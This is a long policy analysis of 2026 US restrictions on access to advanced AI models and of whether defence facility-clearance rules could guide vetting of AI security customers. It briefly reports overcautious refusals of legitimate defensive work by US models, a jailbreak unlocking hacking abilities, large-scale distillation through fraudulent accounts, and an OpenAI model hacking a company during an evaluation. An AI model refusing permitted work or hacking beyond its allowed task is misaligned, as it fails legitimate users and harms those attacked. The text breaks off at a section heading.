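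Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone within hours. Its other models stayed available. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards.

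Accounts differ on how serious the jailbreak was. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's summary of public reporting, describes a method that gave users access to the model's full hacking abilities, including finding unknown flaws and writing exploits. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration and reported that it had found only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. It also complained that the government had provided only verbal evidence. Outsiders therefore can't easily tell who was right.

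Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that officials also thought Anthropic had released Mythos to partners with overly close links to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. DCSA's reviewers consider similar foreign ties when they vet companies for facility clearances.

Yet the letter's terms did not address ownership. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the export rules define a foreign person as someone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful resident, or as an entity not incorporated in the United States. Under this definition, Firm A and its holding company are American even though a foreign group controls them, while a Canadian on a work visa at an American-owned hospital would be foreign. The letter's terms therefore restricted the hospital's employee but not Firm A's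 American testers, although in practice both lost access.

### Whether Commerce had the authority

The Commerce Department cited two legal grounds. The first was a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The second was a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when an export might be diverted to military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. The second ground poorly fits a restriction on every foreign national, and Mayer Brown calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented.

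Using an AI model over the internet may not count as an export at all, because the user receives answers but not the model's weights, the numbers that make the model work. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) advised companies that remote access to cloud software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. Congress is considering a bill that would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's supporters don't think BIS already has it.

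Commerce could reply that access to a model amounts to handing over the technology, because a user who asks enough questions can train a rival model on the answers, which is called distillation. The essay in the Harvard Law Review argues against this by pointing out that the export rules already let foreign nationals in the United States receive compiled software, even though someone could reconstruct the source code from it with enough work. If that possibility doesn't make sharing compiled software a controlled release, the possibility of distillation shouldn't make access to a model one either.

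Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the directive. Commerce withdrew the restriction a week later, so a court may never rule on the directive. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the restriction and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026). Executive Order 14409, by contrast, gives several agencies a part in assessing models.

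### A list of approved organizations

On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a second letter, which removed the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for organizations named in an annex, their foreign national employees, and Anthropic's own foreign national employees. Semafor reported that more than 100 US institutions were approved, including major companies and government agencies. According to Fatimah (2026), *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model*, Anthropic described them as organizations that "operate and defend critical infrastructure", but it was unclear which companies they were.

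Lutnick wrote that appropriate safeguards were in place. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he also reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

The licence requirement applied only to foreign nationals, so an American firm with only American users did not need to be on the list. But Anthropic couldn't reliably sort users by nationality, and it restored access only to the approved organizations, which were named in the annex to a letter not addressed to them. This is the clearest public case of officials deciding which companies could use a particular AI model.

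OpenAI limited a model on the same day, though no public order required it to. At the government's request, it released GPT-5.6 first to a small group of trusted partners and told officials who they were. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and wrote that the company had planned an open launch. GPT-5.6 became widely available on 9 July.

Commerce lifted the licence requirement for both Anthropic models on 30 June (Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). The restriction had lasted 18 days, and the list of approved organizations had mattered legally only for the last four.

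### Gold Eagle and the July reports

The executive order also called for a clearinghouse where the government, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure could coordinate the search for software flaws. It was meant to keep organizations from scanning the same software without coordination, confirm the flaws they found and decide which patches should go out first. The White House launched such a clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, in July.

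That week CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the government would now have to approve the partner lists for Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak. According to The Next Web's summary, *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, one CNBC source expected Gold Eagle to put the White House in charge of deciding which companies could use new models. The order's description of the clearinghouse does not include that role.

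A White House official denied that the government provides "approvals for AI releases" and told CNBC that companies took part voluntarily. The report, however, was about the choice of customers, not the release of models. The report and the denial could both be accurate if officials let developers release any model they liked but expected to see and change the partner lists. But the report's claim comes from two unnamed people, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic lists government approval among its published requirements for ordinary applicants.

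### The unpublished framework

The order's 60 days ended on 1 August. Two days later a White House official announced that the framework was complete, but the administration wouldn't disclose what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had reviewed a draft and sent edits in late July, according to a Politico story cited by Fortune (2026). On 4 August officials went through the framework with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies. Three sources told Axios that the White House had no plans to publish it (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*).

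Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* describes some of the framework's contents, citing people briefed on the meetings. The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". It excludes open models, which anyone can download and run. During the government's 30-day review, developers would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit which employees could use it, and log who did. Officials from several agencies would share the review. The sources expected the framework to leave out many companies with less advanced systems.

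These rules govern developers and models. The accounts of the meetings did not specify who would qualify as a trusted partner, or whether foreign governments could.

Companies that wanted to be partners had little information. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* said membership might be among the most sought-after in corporate America. On 9 September, a coalition of 28 advocacy groups, ranging from Americans for Prosperity on the right to the Center for American Progress on the left, asked the president to publish the framework (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). The next day, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House had still not released it. On 13 October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) described it as still unpublished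 and listed who had access to it among the unanswered questions.

The government's later announcements mostly concern how AI companies control their own models. On 29 September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary one-page promise of internal controls, audits and board oversight (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026). On 4 October the president announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, by about the beginning of February 2027. Its first task included considering how existing liability laws apply to AI companies, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). In early December the accord's signatories committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according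 to a report on a White House statement by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026). None of these commitments includes criteria for choosing customers.

### The case for acting first and writing rules later

Supporters of the administration's approach can point to its speed. Commerce Department spokesman Benno Kass defended the June restriction by noting that officials had addressed their concerns in two weeks. A formal rule would have taken much longer; the Department of Defense's rule on contractors' owners is still unfinished. If a model could help a foreign intelligence service break into hospitals, months of public comment would be a poor response. Mayer Brown, despite its doubts about the law, accepts that the models' reported offensive abilities gave the risk a factual basis.

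A voluntary framework is also easier to adjust while officials learn what the models can do. OpenAI described its limited release of GPT-5.6 as a short-term step while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process. There are good reasons to keep some details secret, since developers could use a published hacking test to train their models to score below the threshold.

Several critics accept that the government sometimes needs to intervene. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a transparent and fair process set out in statute. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* concedes that the June action may have been legitimate, and proposes that Congress let the president temporarily restrict a model, subject to mandatory disclosure and court review. The disagreement is mostly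 about whether officials should have to explain what they are doing and on what authority.

### What critics say the secrecy costs

The Center for American Progress argues that the framework is voluntary in name only, because any developer considering a refusal now knows what happened to Anthropic. Its evidence is that OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 two weeks after Commerce restricted Anthropic's models. That timing makes pressure plausible, though OpenAI had its own reasons to cooperate with a government that buys its services. *What Should Be Done*, from the newsletter Hyperdimensional, similarly calls the order an involuntary preapproval regime in practice. The newsletter carries a disclaimer that it does not represent OpenAI's views. Conner wrote both the Center for American Progress article and the October one, so those two articles are not independent.

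Secret criteria could also hide favouritism. A Center for American Progress article describes a hypothetical case in which officials accept the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner and reject the Democratic National Committee just before an election. The article gives no example of officials actually choosing a customer for political reasons, but outsiders could not easily detect it if they did.

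The coalition's letter emphasizes competition. A framework that only the largest developers can read may entrench them, because smaller companies have to guess what officials want. *The White House gave Big Tech an AI cheat sheet*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, makes the same complaint from the right. The argument also applies to customers, since a bank that is already an OpenAI partner can ask its contacts how to qualify, while a small security firm may have no such contacts.

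In a letter to the administration, five Democratic senators raised a different problem, that customers who fear losing a model overnight may switch to Chinese ones (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). They cited a company that OpenAI's models hacked during an internal evaluation in July. The company had to use a Chinese model to investigate the attack because leading US models refused much of the work. The developers' own safeguards, rather than government restrictions, caused those refusals, but the example still shows that turning away a legitimate defender can push it towards a foreign supplier. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, also warned that the United States could lose the AI race if it slowed itself down with rules that the rest of the world would ignore.

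The new testing process needs staff, and the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, reported that the administration had cut a third of the staff of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, one of the bodies responsible for it.

### Published rules and the right to object

Before Firm A applies for a facility clearance, it can read the NISPOM rule, see that its owners are the likely obstacle and prepare a special security agreement. The outcome is still uncertain because DCSA has discretion. A firm that wants to become a trusted partner has no comparable document, so it can't know whether foreign ownership matters.

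Officials could publish such a document without revealing their classified tests. A hacker would learn very little about how the government measures a model from reading, for example, that hospital operators qualify or that security contractors need an operator to nominate them. Publishing an ownership limit would help some investors keep their stakes just below it, but the thresholds on SF 328 carry the same risk and have been public for years.

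The clearance system publishes its rules but gives companies only a limited right to contest its decisions. A company can dispute a finding of foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI), but it cannot appeal a refusal made because no protective measures would be adequate.

Trusted partners have no published procedure for disputing decisions. The senators asked the administration what notice "affected companies" would get, whether those companies could submit technical evidence, how soon officials would decide and how a company could appeal. The senators were responding mainly to the treatment of Anthropic and OpenAI, so officials could set up an appeal for developers and still leave customers without one. If Firm A were left off a partner list, it might never learn whether officials objected to its owners, considered it too small or had never looked at it.

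## Applying company clearance to AI customers

An agency or developer publishing criteria for AI customers could borrow much from the clearance system. But officials designed that system to stop leaks, and a developer also has to worry about attacks.

### Leaks and attacks

A customer firm with privileged AI security access can cause harm in several ways. It can use the model to attack someone. Its staff can pass on what the model produces, such as a working exploit. Or the firm can collect enough of the model's answers to train a rival model, a practice called distillation.

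Clearance controls work best against the theft of exploits, because a firm can guard an exploit like any other file. They do much less to stop approved customers from using exploits in attacks. A cleared engineer does no harm by reading a Secret radar design, but an approved tester who asks for an exploit may use it on a server without the owner's permission. A facility clearance does not provide evidence that a target's owner has agreed to a test, so AI vetting needs to require that evidence for each job.

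An operator could avoid the problem by not giving customers access to the model. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a report on giving defenders better access to AI than attackers, describes a scheme in which the operator of a highly capable model runs simulated attacks for other organizations as a service. A hospital would receive a list of its weaknesses without ever using the model. The operator would have very few users to vet, though it would still have to confirm that the hospital owned the network being tested. Firm A, whose business is running such tests, would lose the work.

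### The parts, one by one

| Part of the clearance system | What it would become for a customer firm | Who could run it | Would it work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | A client confirms that it has hired the firm to test its systems | The developer | Partly, because an impostor could invent a client |
| Eligibility conditions | Legal registration, a lawful record and proof of testing skill | The developer or an outside accreditor | Yes, against crude impostors |
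| Cleared managers | Background checks on a responsible officer and on everyone who can create or reset accounts | The firm, through an outside checker | Partly, because a clean record does not rule out a later theft |
| Ownership form | A short declaration of who controls the firm and who runs its computers | The developer or a shared vetting body | For honest firms |
| Mitigation agreement | A letter in which the owner promises to stay away from the model and its output | The developer | Barely |
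| Separation plans | Sign-in, devices and logs that the owner's staff cannot reach | The firm, with technical checks by the developer | Yes, better than any other part |
| Inspection | Continuous monitoring and spot checks of clients' permission | The developer | Well for bulk copying, less well for a single attack |
| Revocation | Immediate suspension | The developer | Quickly, but it cannot recall earlier answers |

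**Sponsor.** The nearest equivalent to the sponsoring agency is the firm's client. Anthropic already accepts a client reference as part of a small firm's evidence. A real sponsor rule would also have the client tell the developer which systems the firm may test. This would help show that the firm has authorization as well as a need for access. But many people who do useful work have no client, such as independent researchers who look for flaws in open-source software on their own initiative. *Asymmetry by Design* includes a scheme that would give many of these researchers help with writing exploits. Requiring a sponsor would shut them out, so sponsorship makes more sense as one route among several.

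The eligibility conditions of registration and a lawful business record transfer easily to AI customers. A developer has to add a test of skill, because it has no contracting agency to judge the firm's competence. *Asymmetry by Design* suggests that an outside body could accredit applicants, partly because some of them may compete with the developer. Such competition is a practical concern for a security firm whose application includes client contracts.

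An outside body could also save firms from repeated vetting. Under the NISPOM rule in eCFR, one cognizant security agency does not redo another agency's work on a company that already has an appropriate final clearance. OpenAI and Anthropic each run their own checks, so Firm A has to pass both. But an impostor who fooled the outside body would get access from every AI company that relied on it.

**Cleared managers.** A developer cannot grant a personal clearance, but it can ask for background checks on the people who control access to its model. The clearance system concentrates on people with power over the company's classified work. For a model, the equivalent people are those who can create accounts, reset passwords or register security keys, and they may include junior IT contractors.

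Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* proposes that AI developers scale the vetting of their own staff to the harm each person could do. Most staff would need only a check of their legal status and of official lists, while people who run cyber evaluations would also answer questions about foreign contacts. The same approach would suit customer firms, with the deeper check for testers and account administrators.

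The article also describes a law that makes it awkward to look into foreign influence. In California, an employer that commissions an investigative report on an employee must get written permission and let the employee ask for a copy. A June 2026 presidential memorandum offers AI companies federal help with vetting personnel. Extending that help from developers' staff to the staff of thousands of customers would be a much bigger job.

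The ownership form, SF 328, is far too long for vetting AI customers. A developer needs to know who controls the customer, all the way up the ownership chain, whether any other investor has a board seat or special access to information, and who runs the customer's email and sign-in system. It also needs the customer to promise to report changes, but it has no use for a list of every foreign supplier.

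A developer would find it harder than DCSA to verify a company's answers. It has no counterintelligence files to compare them with, and it can punish a lie only by closing the account or suing. Chip manufacturers also have to judge buyers from the outside, and the House Select Committee on the CCP found that Chinese firms used shell companies to get past the manufacturers' checks.

The mitigation agreement is the part of company clearance that transfers worst to AI customers. Somebody has to approve the outside directors, supervise them and hear their complaints, and a software supplier has neither the authority nor much reason to do it. Owners accept such terms because classified contracts can be a large part of a company's business, but few would rearrange a board to get a better model.

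If a firm already has a special security agreement (SSA), a developer could treat the agreement as good evidence that officials know who the owner is and that someone is monitoring the arrangement. It would not prove that the model was safe from the owner, because the security committee guards classified and export-controlled information, and an exploit that Firm A wrote for a bank might be neither.

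**Separation plans.** Anthropic and OpenAI already require much of this, including strong sign-in. The missing requirement is that nobody outside the customer firm can administer the accounts. Developers can check part of this themselves, for example from the sign-in service an account uses and the networks its requests come from, whereas DCSA relies heavily on diagrams the company draws. For higher-risk models, *Asymmetry by Design* raises the possibility of limiting access to secured terminals in controlled facilities. Such a setup would resemble a classified workspace, which few small firms have.

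An AI developer can inspect every request, which helps most against bulk copying. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists warning signs that include continuous use, day and night, new subscriptions that immediately reach their limits, and coordinated behaviour across groups of accounts. An honest testing firm that leaves AI agents running overnight would show some of the same signs, so a person has to review the account before the developer closes it.

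Monitoring is weaker against a single attack, but a developer could partly compensate with a simple audit. Every few months, it could pick ten of the firm's past jobs at random, ask for the signed permission for each, and call the clients.

**Revocation.** A developer can cut off a customer within seconds. The US agencies that issued the warning about copying also suggest giving suspected copiers worse answers without telling them. That is a reasonable way to spoil a rival's training data, but developers who suspect a vetted customer should suspend its access openly. If they secretly gave worse answers to a security firm they had suspected by mistake, the firm might miss a serious flaw and tell a hospital that its network was safe.

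Revocation by one AI developer also doesn't bind the others. A firm that loses its facility clearance loses it for the whole programme, but a firm that OpenAI rejects can still apply to Anthropic. Sharing the names of rejected firms would fix this, but one developer's mistake would then count against an innocent firm with every developer, so sharing would need an appeal procedure.

### When the gatekeeper sells the product

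The government owns the secrets it protects, and DCSA gains nothing by clearing one more company. An AI developer, by contrast, earns money from each customer it approves, but it also takes the blame if a customer attacks someone. Rather than approve everyone, it is more likely to favor large, well-known customers and refuse small ones, whose business barely justifies the cost of checking them.

Scarce access also gives a developer influence. According to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), organizations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence and security institute RUSI, accepts that there are good reasons for access tiers. Its complaint is about accountability, specifically who sets the tiers, what published criteria they use, and what an excluded firm can do about it. Publishing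 the conditions for access would address part of this complaint.

The availability of other models also limits how strict a developer can usefully be. A firm that OpenAI or Anthropic refuses can download an open-weight model, whereas nobody can buy the Air Force's secrets from a second supplier. RUSI says the gap in hacking ability between open and closed models has narrowed sharply, although closed models still do better at the deepest reasoning about exploits. If that gap closed, vetting would mostly inconvenience honest customers.

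The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) similarly objects that the effort to keep models from bad actors may draw money and attention away from patching and building sturdier systems. Developers pay for most of the vetting and system operators pay for most of the patching, so the money need not come from the same budget, though political attention is harder to divide.

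### Does ownership predict misuse?

The case for asking customers about their owners depends on an argument that its supporters rarely set out in full. It goes roughly like this:

1. Whoever controls a firm can direct how it uses a model, or get hold of what the model produces.
2. Some owners would do this, because they want to or because their governments can force them.
3. A developer can find out who controls a firm.
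4. An owner who is refused access in this way cannot easily get it in another.
5. So refusing firms with dangerous owners will prevent a good deal of misuse.

The first premise is sound because an owner that can replace the directors will usually get its way in the end, though honest testers might resign or report it. But control isn't necessary for misuse. Peter Williams sold Trenchant's exploits without help from the company's owner.

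The second premise is true of some owners, but it is hard to say how many. Anthropic bases its ownership rule on the legal power certain governments have over companies, which is a fact about countries rather than any particular firm.

Suppose that 1,000 firms apply for access, that hostile countries control 50 of them, and that 10% of those 50 would misuse the model, compared with 2% of the rest. (These numbers are invented, and nobody seems to have published real ones.) Firms under hostile control would then be five times as likely to misuse the model, but refusing all 50 would stop 5 misusers, admit 19, and turn away 45 harmless firms. The policy could still be right if a state's hackers would do far more damage than the other 19 put together, so the argument depends on how bad the worst cases are as well as how often they occur.

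The best evidence for the second premise concerns the copying of AI models. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

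The NSA, CISA and FBI made a broader accusation in September 2026. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names six companies and dates the copying back to at least late 2024.

All the companies in these reports come from a country that Anthropic doesn't serve, but this is limited evidence for ownership checks. The investigators were looking for Chinese copiers, so their findings can't show how often other customers did the same. At least one American competitor did something similar. According to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* (2026), OpenAI says Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination that his company xAI trained its models on OpenAI's output. Commercial rivalry is enough to explain much of the copying. The agencies believe that the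 Chinese government probably knew about it, which is a weaker claim than saying the government ordered it. A company that copies a model to save on training also would not necessarily hack a hospital.

The third premise holds for a firm that is well known or answers honestly, but not for a careful owner who uses a shell company.

The fourth premise is the weakest. The agencies report that Moonshot extracted significant data from Fable 5, which came out nine months after Anthropic announced its ownership rule. The copiers did not have to declare an owner, because they bought access through proxy services that resell it. Anthropic describes one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying with other customers' requests. Whenever Anthropic banned an account, another took its place. The sign-up process failed to reveal who was behind the accounts, and Anthropic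 identified the laboratories only through later monitoring, using network addresses, request metadata and tips from industry partners.

Hackers have also used commercially available models. RUSI cites Anthropic's account of a Chinese state-sponsored group that used one, with added software, to automate most of an operation against about 30 targets in late 2025.

Privileged access should be harder to get by fraud than ordinary access, because a fake testing firm with a year's history, certified staff and real clients is expensive to set up, while twenty thousand fake accounts may be cheap. Even so, Anthropic listed security research programmes, educational accounts and startups among the routes that fraudsters exploited most, and tightened its checks on all three.

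This points to a better argument for ownership checks than the one above. As developers get better at spotting fake firms, buying a real one becomes more attractive. Firm A already has the certificates, client references and clean record that a foreign intelligence service would need years to build, and it would keep them all if the service bought its holding company. An ownership check might catch very few customers and still be worth having, because without it a buyer could get around all the other checks.

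It makes sense to refuse the strongest tools to a firm that a hostile government controls, and to require every approved firm to report a change of control. It makes much less sense to treat foreign ownership in general as a mark against an applicant. For a firm with a British or Japanese parent, it is more useful to check whether the parent's staff can access the model.

### Customers outside the United States

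If developers copied the rule that a cleared company must be organized and located in the United States, they would lose many legitimate customers, including Project Glasswing's foreign partners. RUSI warns that shutting out allies would push them towards building their own models or relying on open-weight ones.

Several allied governments also vet companies before letting them handle classified information, and a developer could accept their decisions in place of an American one. There is a precedent for accepting foreign clearances of people, though not of companies. According to Just Security, American arms export rules allow certain transfers to a foreign company's employees if the company relies on a clearance from its own government. Otherwise, the company must screen employees for substantive contacts with certain countries, such as regular travel or business ties. It is sensible to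 accept a trusted government's vetting where it exists and specify another check where it doesn't.

A developer could infer from an allied company clearance that officials with access to intelligence had reviewed the firm and found it acceptable. But each government worries about owners who are foreign to it, so British officials might spend time on a French shareholder who is of no interest to an American developer. They would probably view a hostile state's investment fund much as Washington does. Like an American clearance, an allied one would give no information about how a firm behaves during tests.

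The larger problem is that most penetration testers, in Britain and elsewhere, never do classified work and so would have no clearance to show. A developer might also have trouble confirming a clearance, since governments arrange to share this information with each other and not with software companies. Allied clearances could reasonably count as one accepted credential, alongside a testing accreditation such as CREST, but requiring one would exclude almost everyone.

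### Published proposals

*Asymmetry by Design* is the most detailed proposal for deciding who should get AI models with strong hacking abilities. It recommends that developers restrict access more tightly as models become more capable. They would promote low-risk tools widely, manage access to riskier ones, and deny the most dangerous ones to all but a few defenders.

Its example of managed access has three levels. Major software suppliers and security vendors would get nearly unrestricted use. Startups, smaller security vendors and researchers could get help with proof-of-concept exploits, but not a detailed plan for attacking a particular target. The ordinary safeguards would still apply to everyone else. Firm A would probably fall in the middle level, so it couldn't get the detailed attack plans its clients pay for.

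The report suggests verifying an applicant's legal status, its security practices and the backgrounds of particular staff, and repeating these checks regularly, but it doesn't include ownership among them. It focuses on how well a defender can protect the tool and how many people depend on it, questions DCSA mostly leaves to others.

Other proposals cover parts of the problem:

- RUSI's *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* concerns outside experts who test models for safety, and RUSI has set up a taskforce of specialists from AI laboratories, evaluators and security to work on it.
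- *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) identifies inconsistent customer verification as a weakness of cloud and computing providers, and notes that no binding regime verifies access to models. It also recommends that companies selling synthetic DNA combine a customer's separate orders before screening them. AI developers could do the same with requests, since a customer can split an attack across several accounts.
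- The NSA, CISA and FBI want developers to share intelligence with cloud platforms and resellers, so that copying spread across several services becomes visible. Help Net Security reports that they also want stronger checks on account holders' identity.
- Two House committees reached similar conclusions about proxy networks in a later report. They recommended tougher action against unauthorized copying and common standards with allies, according to Yeni Şafak, but Congress had not enacted their proposals.

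None of these proposals appears to use the facility clearance as a model for vetting AI customers, though a less prominent one may. The closest comparison is in a ClearanceJobs article, which argues that protecting advanced AI takes the same secure facilities, trusted people and rigorous oversight as protecting classified programmes. However, the article is about developers guarding their own models. Just Security's proposal borrows the technology control plan from export control, but also for developers' employees.

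The omission is understandable because people who write about AI access mostly come from cybersecurity, where the usual questions are who is logging in and what they are doing. People in a different profession ask who can dismiss that person.

### Three decisions on Firm A

Suppose Firm A applies for access to a model that will help with penetration testing. The decision depends on its owner and on how the developer vets customers:

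| Design | Private British owner | Hostile government, declared | Hostile government, concealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration only | Approve | Refuse | Approve by mistake |
| Declaration and monitoring | Approve once Firm A controls its own sign-in | Refuse | Approve by mistake, with some chance of discovery later |
| Full mitigation | Approve if Firm A already has an SSA; otherwise it probably gives up | Refuse | Better chance of discovery before approval |

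If the developer relies only on a declaration, the wording of the form matters a great deal. If it asks for the majority shareholder, Firm A can truthfully name an American holding company, and the developer won't learn about the foreign group. If it asks who controls each owner up to the top, Firm A has to name the group or lie.

The venture fund is harder to assess because Firm A doesn't know who the fund's investors are and can only report that it doesn't know. A developer could reasonably accept the fund's 8% stake without their names, provided the fund has no board seat, no board observer and no special reports on the firm's tools. Requiring the names would exclude many startups because of a shareholder who has no control over the company.

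A declaration does not address the holding company's administrators, so the developer would approve the British-owned firm without knowing that people outside it could use the model.

Under declaration and monitoring, the developer asks about sign-in, keeps records of requests and checks a sample of clients' permissions. It should approve Firm A, which is British-owned, on condition that the firm moves its model accounts to a system that only its own staff administer. Firm A can do this without changing its board or asking the group to give up any votes.

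If a hostile government secretly owned a testing firm, monitoring would probably reveal any attempt to copy the model in bulk, and the permission checks might reveal an attack on a system that belonged to no client. Neither would catch a tester who wrote an exploit for a genuine job and then gave it to the owner on the owner's orders. Ownership matters most in that case, where seeing every request is least useful to the developer.

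Under full mitigation, Firm A would need everything that comes with a special security agreement (SSA), from outside directors to regular inspections. If the firm had already signed an SSA for its classified contract, it could add the model accounts to its existing plans, and the developer could approve the firm with little extra work. Without that contract, no official would choose or supervise the directors. The British group would have little reason to accept them just to get a software subscription, and Firm A would probably use a weaker model instead.

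An AI developer would refuse a company that disclosed a hostile government's control, as DCSA probably would. A government that hid its control would have to supply a stock ledger, an ownership chart and shareholder agreements that were false but consistent with one another. A patient intelligence service could do this, but producing the documents would give it many more chances to make a mistake.

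For the British-owned firm, monitoring and a separate sign-in system are enough. The group has no evident interest in breaking into anyone's network, and the remaining danger is an administrator with too much access, which outside directors would do little to prevent. Full mitigation is worth considering only for the most dangerous access, such as the tier in which Anthropic lets up to 25 people test power grids. Even there, a developer would do better to copy DCSA's document requirements than its use of outside directors, because it could check a stock ledger itself but would have no one to supervise a board.

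## What vetting costs in time and money

Cost would partly determine whether Firm A's owners accept outside directors, or even a separate sign-in system. The government has published some cost totals for the existing clearance system, but they are old and rough. They don't show what a single firm pays for directors, networks or lawyers, so any estimate of the cost of vetting an AI customer must rest partly on assumptions.

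### What companies spend on protecting secrets

Cleared companies spent an estimated $1.49 billion protecting classified information in fiscal year 2017, almost 17% more than the year before, according to ISOO's *2017 Report to the President*. The federal government spent $18.39 billion. The National Archives' *2005 Report on Cost Estimates for Security Classification Activities* put industry's costs at $1.5 billion and the government's at $7.7 billion. These figures imply that government spending more than doubled while industry spending did not grow, which is hard to believe. The 2005 industry estimate came from companies that volunteered, which may explain some of the discrepancy.

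DCSA's *Industry Cost Collection Report Survey* (2020) describes a later and better method of estimating costs. The agency sorted the 3,888 facilities approved to store classified material into five classes by size and complexity. It planned to survey all 513 facilities in the four larger classes and a random third of the 3,375 smallest, and expected about 70% to answer. It would then multiply the average cost in each class by the number of facilities in that class.

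This method leaves out the facilities that don't store classified material, which are the majority. They spend less, but each still needs a security officer and an insider threat programme. DCSA also planned to discard answers more than 1.96 standard errors from the average. The standard error measures how uncertain the average is, and in a large group it is much smaller than ordinary differences between facilities. Read literally, the rule would throw out most of the answers, so DCSA may have meant the standard deviation. In an earlier description of the survey, written for ISOO's cost collection, the upper end of the estimated range was the maximum cost of "security labor", so the estimate may leave out some spending on safes, networks and lawyers.

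Dividing $1.49 billion by 3,888 facilities gives about $383,000 each, although the two figures come from different years. The 21 largest facilities presumably spend many times that, and most small ones much less. The survey had only two questions, so its results don't separate the cost of directors from the cost of networks.

ISOO distrusts similar figures from government agencies. Its *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) lists agencies' reported spending on security clearance investigations as $1.5 billion in 2021, about $714 million in 2022, roughly $300 million in 2023 and $983 million in 2024. ISOO could not tell whether spending had really changed that much or agencies had changed how they counted it.

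Training employees adds to the cost. Contractors' staff completed 338,136 courses related to the programme in fiscal year 2025, according to GAO. If each course took an hour, their time would have cost about $22 million at $66.23 an hour, the rate the Department of Defense uses for a mid-level employee, including overhead.

### What DCSA spends

DCSA spent $163.2 million on industrial security in fiscal year 2025, up from a low of $102.8 million two years earlier. Part of the increase paid for early work on replacing the agency's slow database. DCSA expects the new system to cost about $163 million in all and to be complete in fiscal year 2028.

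GAO counted 479 industrial security staff in 2025, up from 403 the year before. Of the 76 new posts, 42 went to headquarters, partly to prepare for vetting more companies. There were about 12,500 facilities, or 38 for each of the 329 field employees, and the 2025 budget came to $13,000 per facility. The national centre that oversees about 5,000 lower-risk facilities had 58 people in June 2025, or one for every 86 facilities.

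The field staff completed about 14 security reviews each that year. They also advise companies and approve classified computer systems, so the number doesn't show how many reviews an inspector could do working on reviews full-time.

### How long a clearance takes

DCSA regularly reports how long it takes to clear people. In the first quarter of fiscal year 2026, contractor employees waited an average of 156 days for a Secret clearance and 227 days for Top Secret, according to ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026). Those averages cover only the fastest 90% of cases.

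Official averages are harder to find for facility clearances and FOCI agreements than for personnel clearances, but the personnel figures give a rough minimum because a company has to wait for its essential managers to be cleared. If Firm A's chief executive has never held a clearance, the firm should expect to wait at least five months for access to Secret information, and it cannot use an interim clearance while its foreign ownership is unmitigated. Outside directors who already hold clearances would save time, but other foreign-owned applicants want them too.

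The agreement can take longer. Leonardo DRS worked under interim terms for about four years before it signed its final proxy agreement. A 60-person firm with one foreign owner should need much less time, though DCSA must still approve its directors and review its plans for networks and shared services.

The government limits the queue by clearing few companies that don't need a clearance. According to the 2020 notice that added the NISPOM rule to the Code of Federal Regulations, only the winning bidder goes through the process if companies can bid without seeing classified information. Agencies are also supposed to allow enough time for clearance when they plan a contract. An AI developer can't limit its queue this way because it isn't choosing a single winner among the firms that want its model, so it has to check every serious applicant.

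### The price of the May 2026 rule

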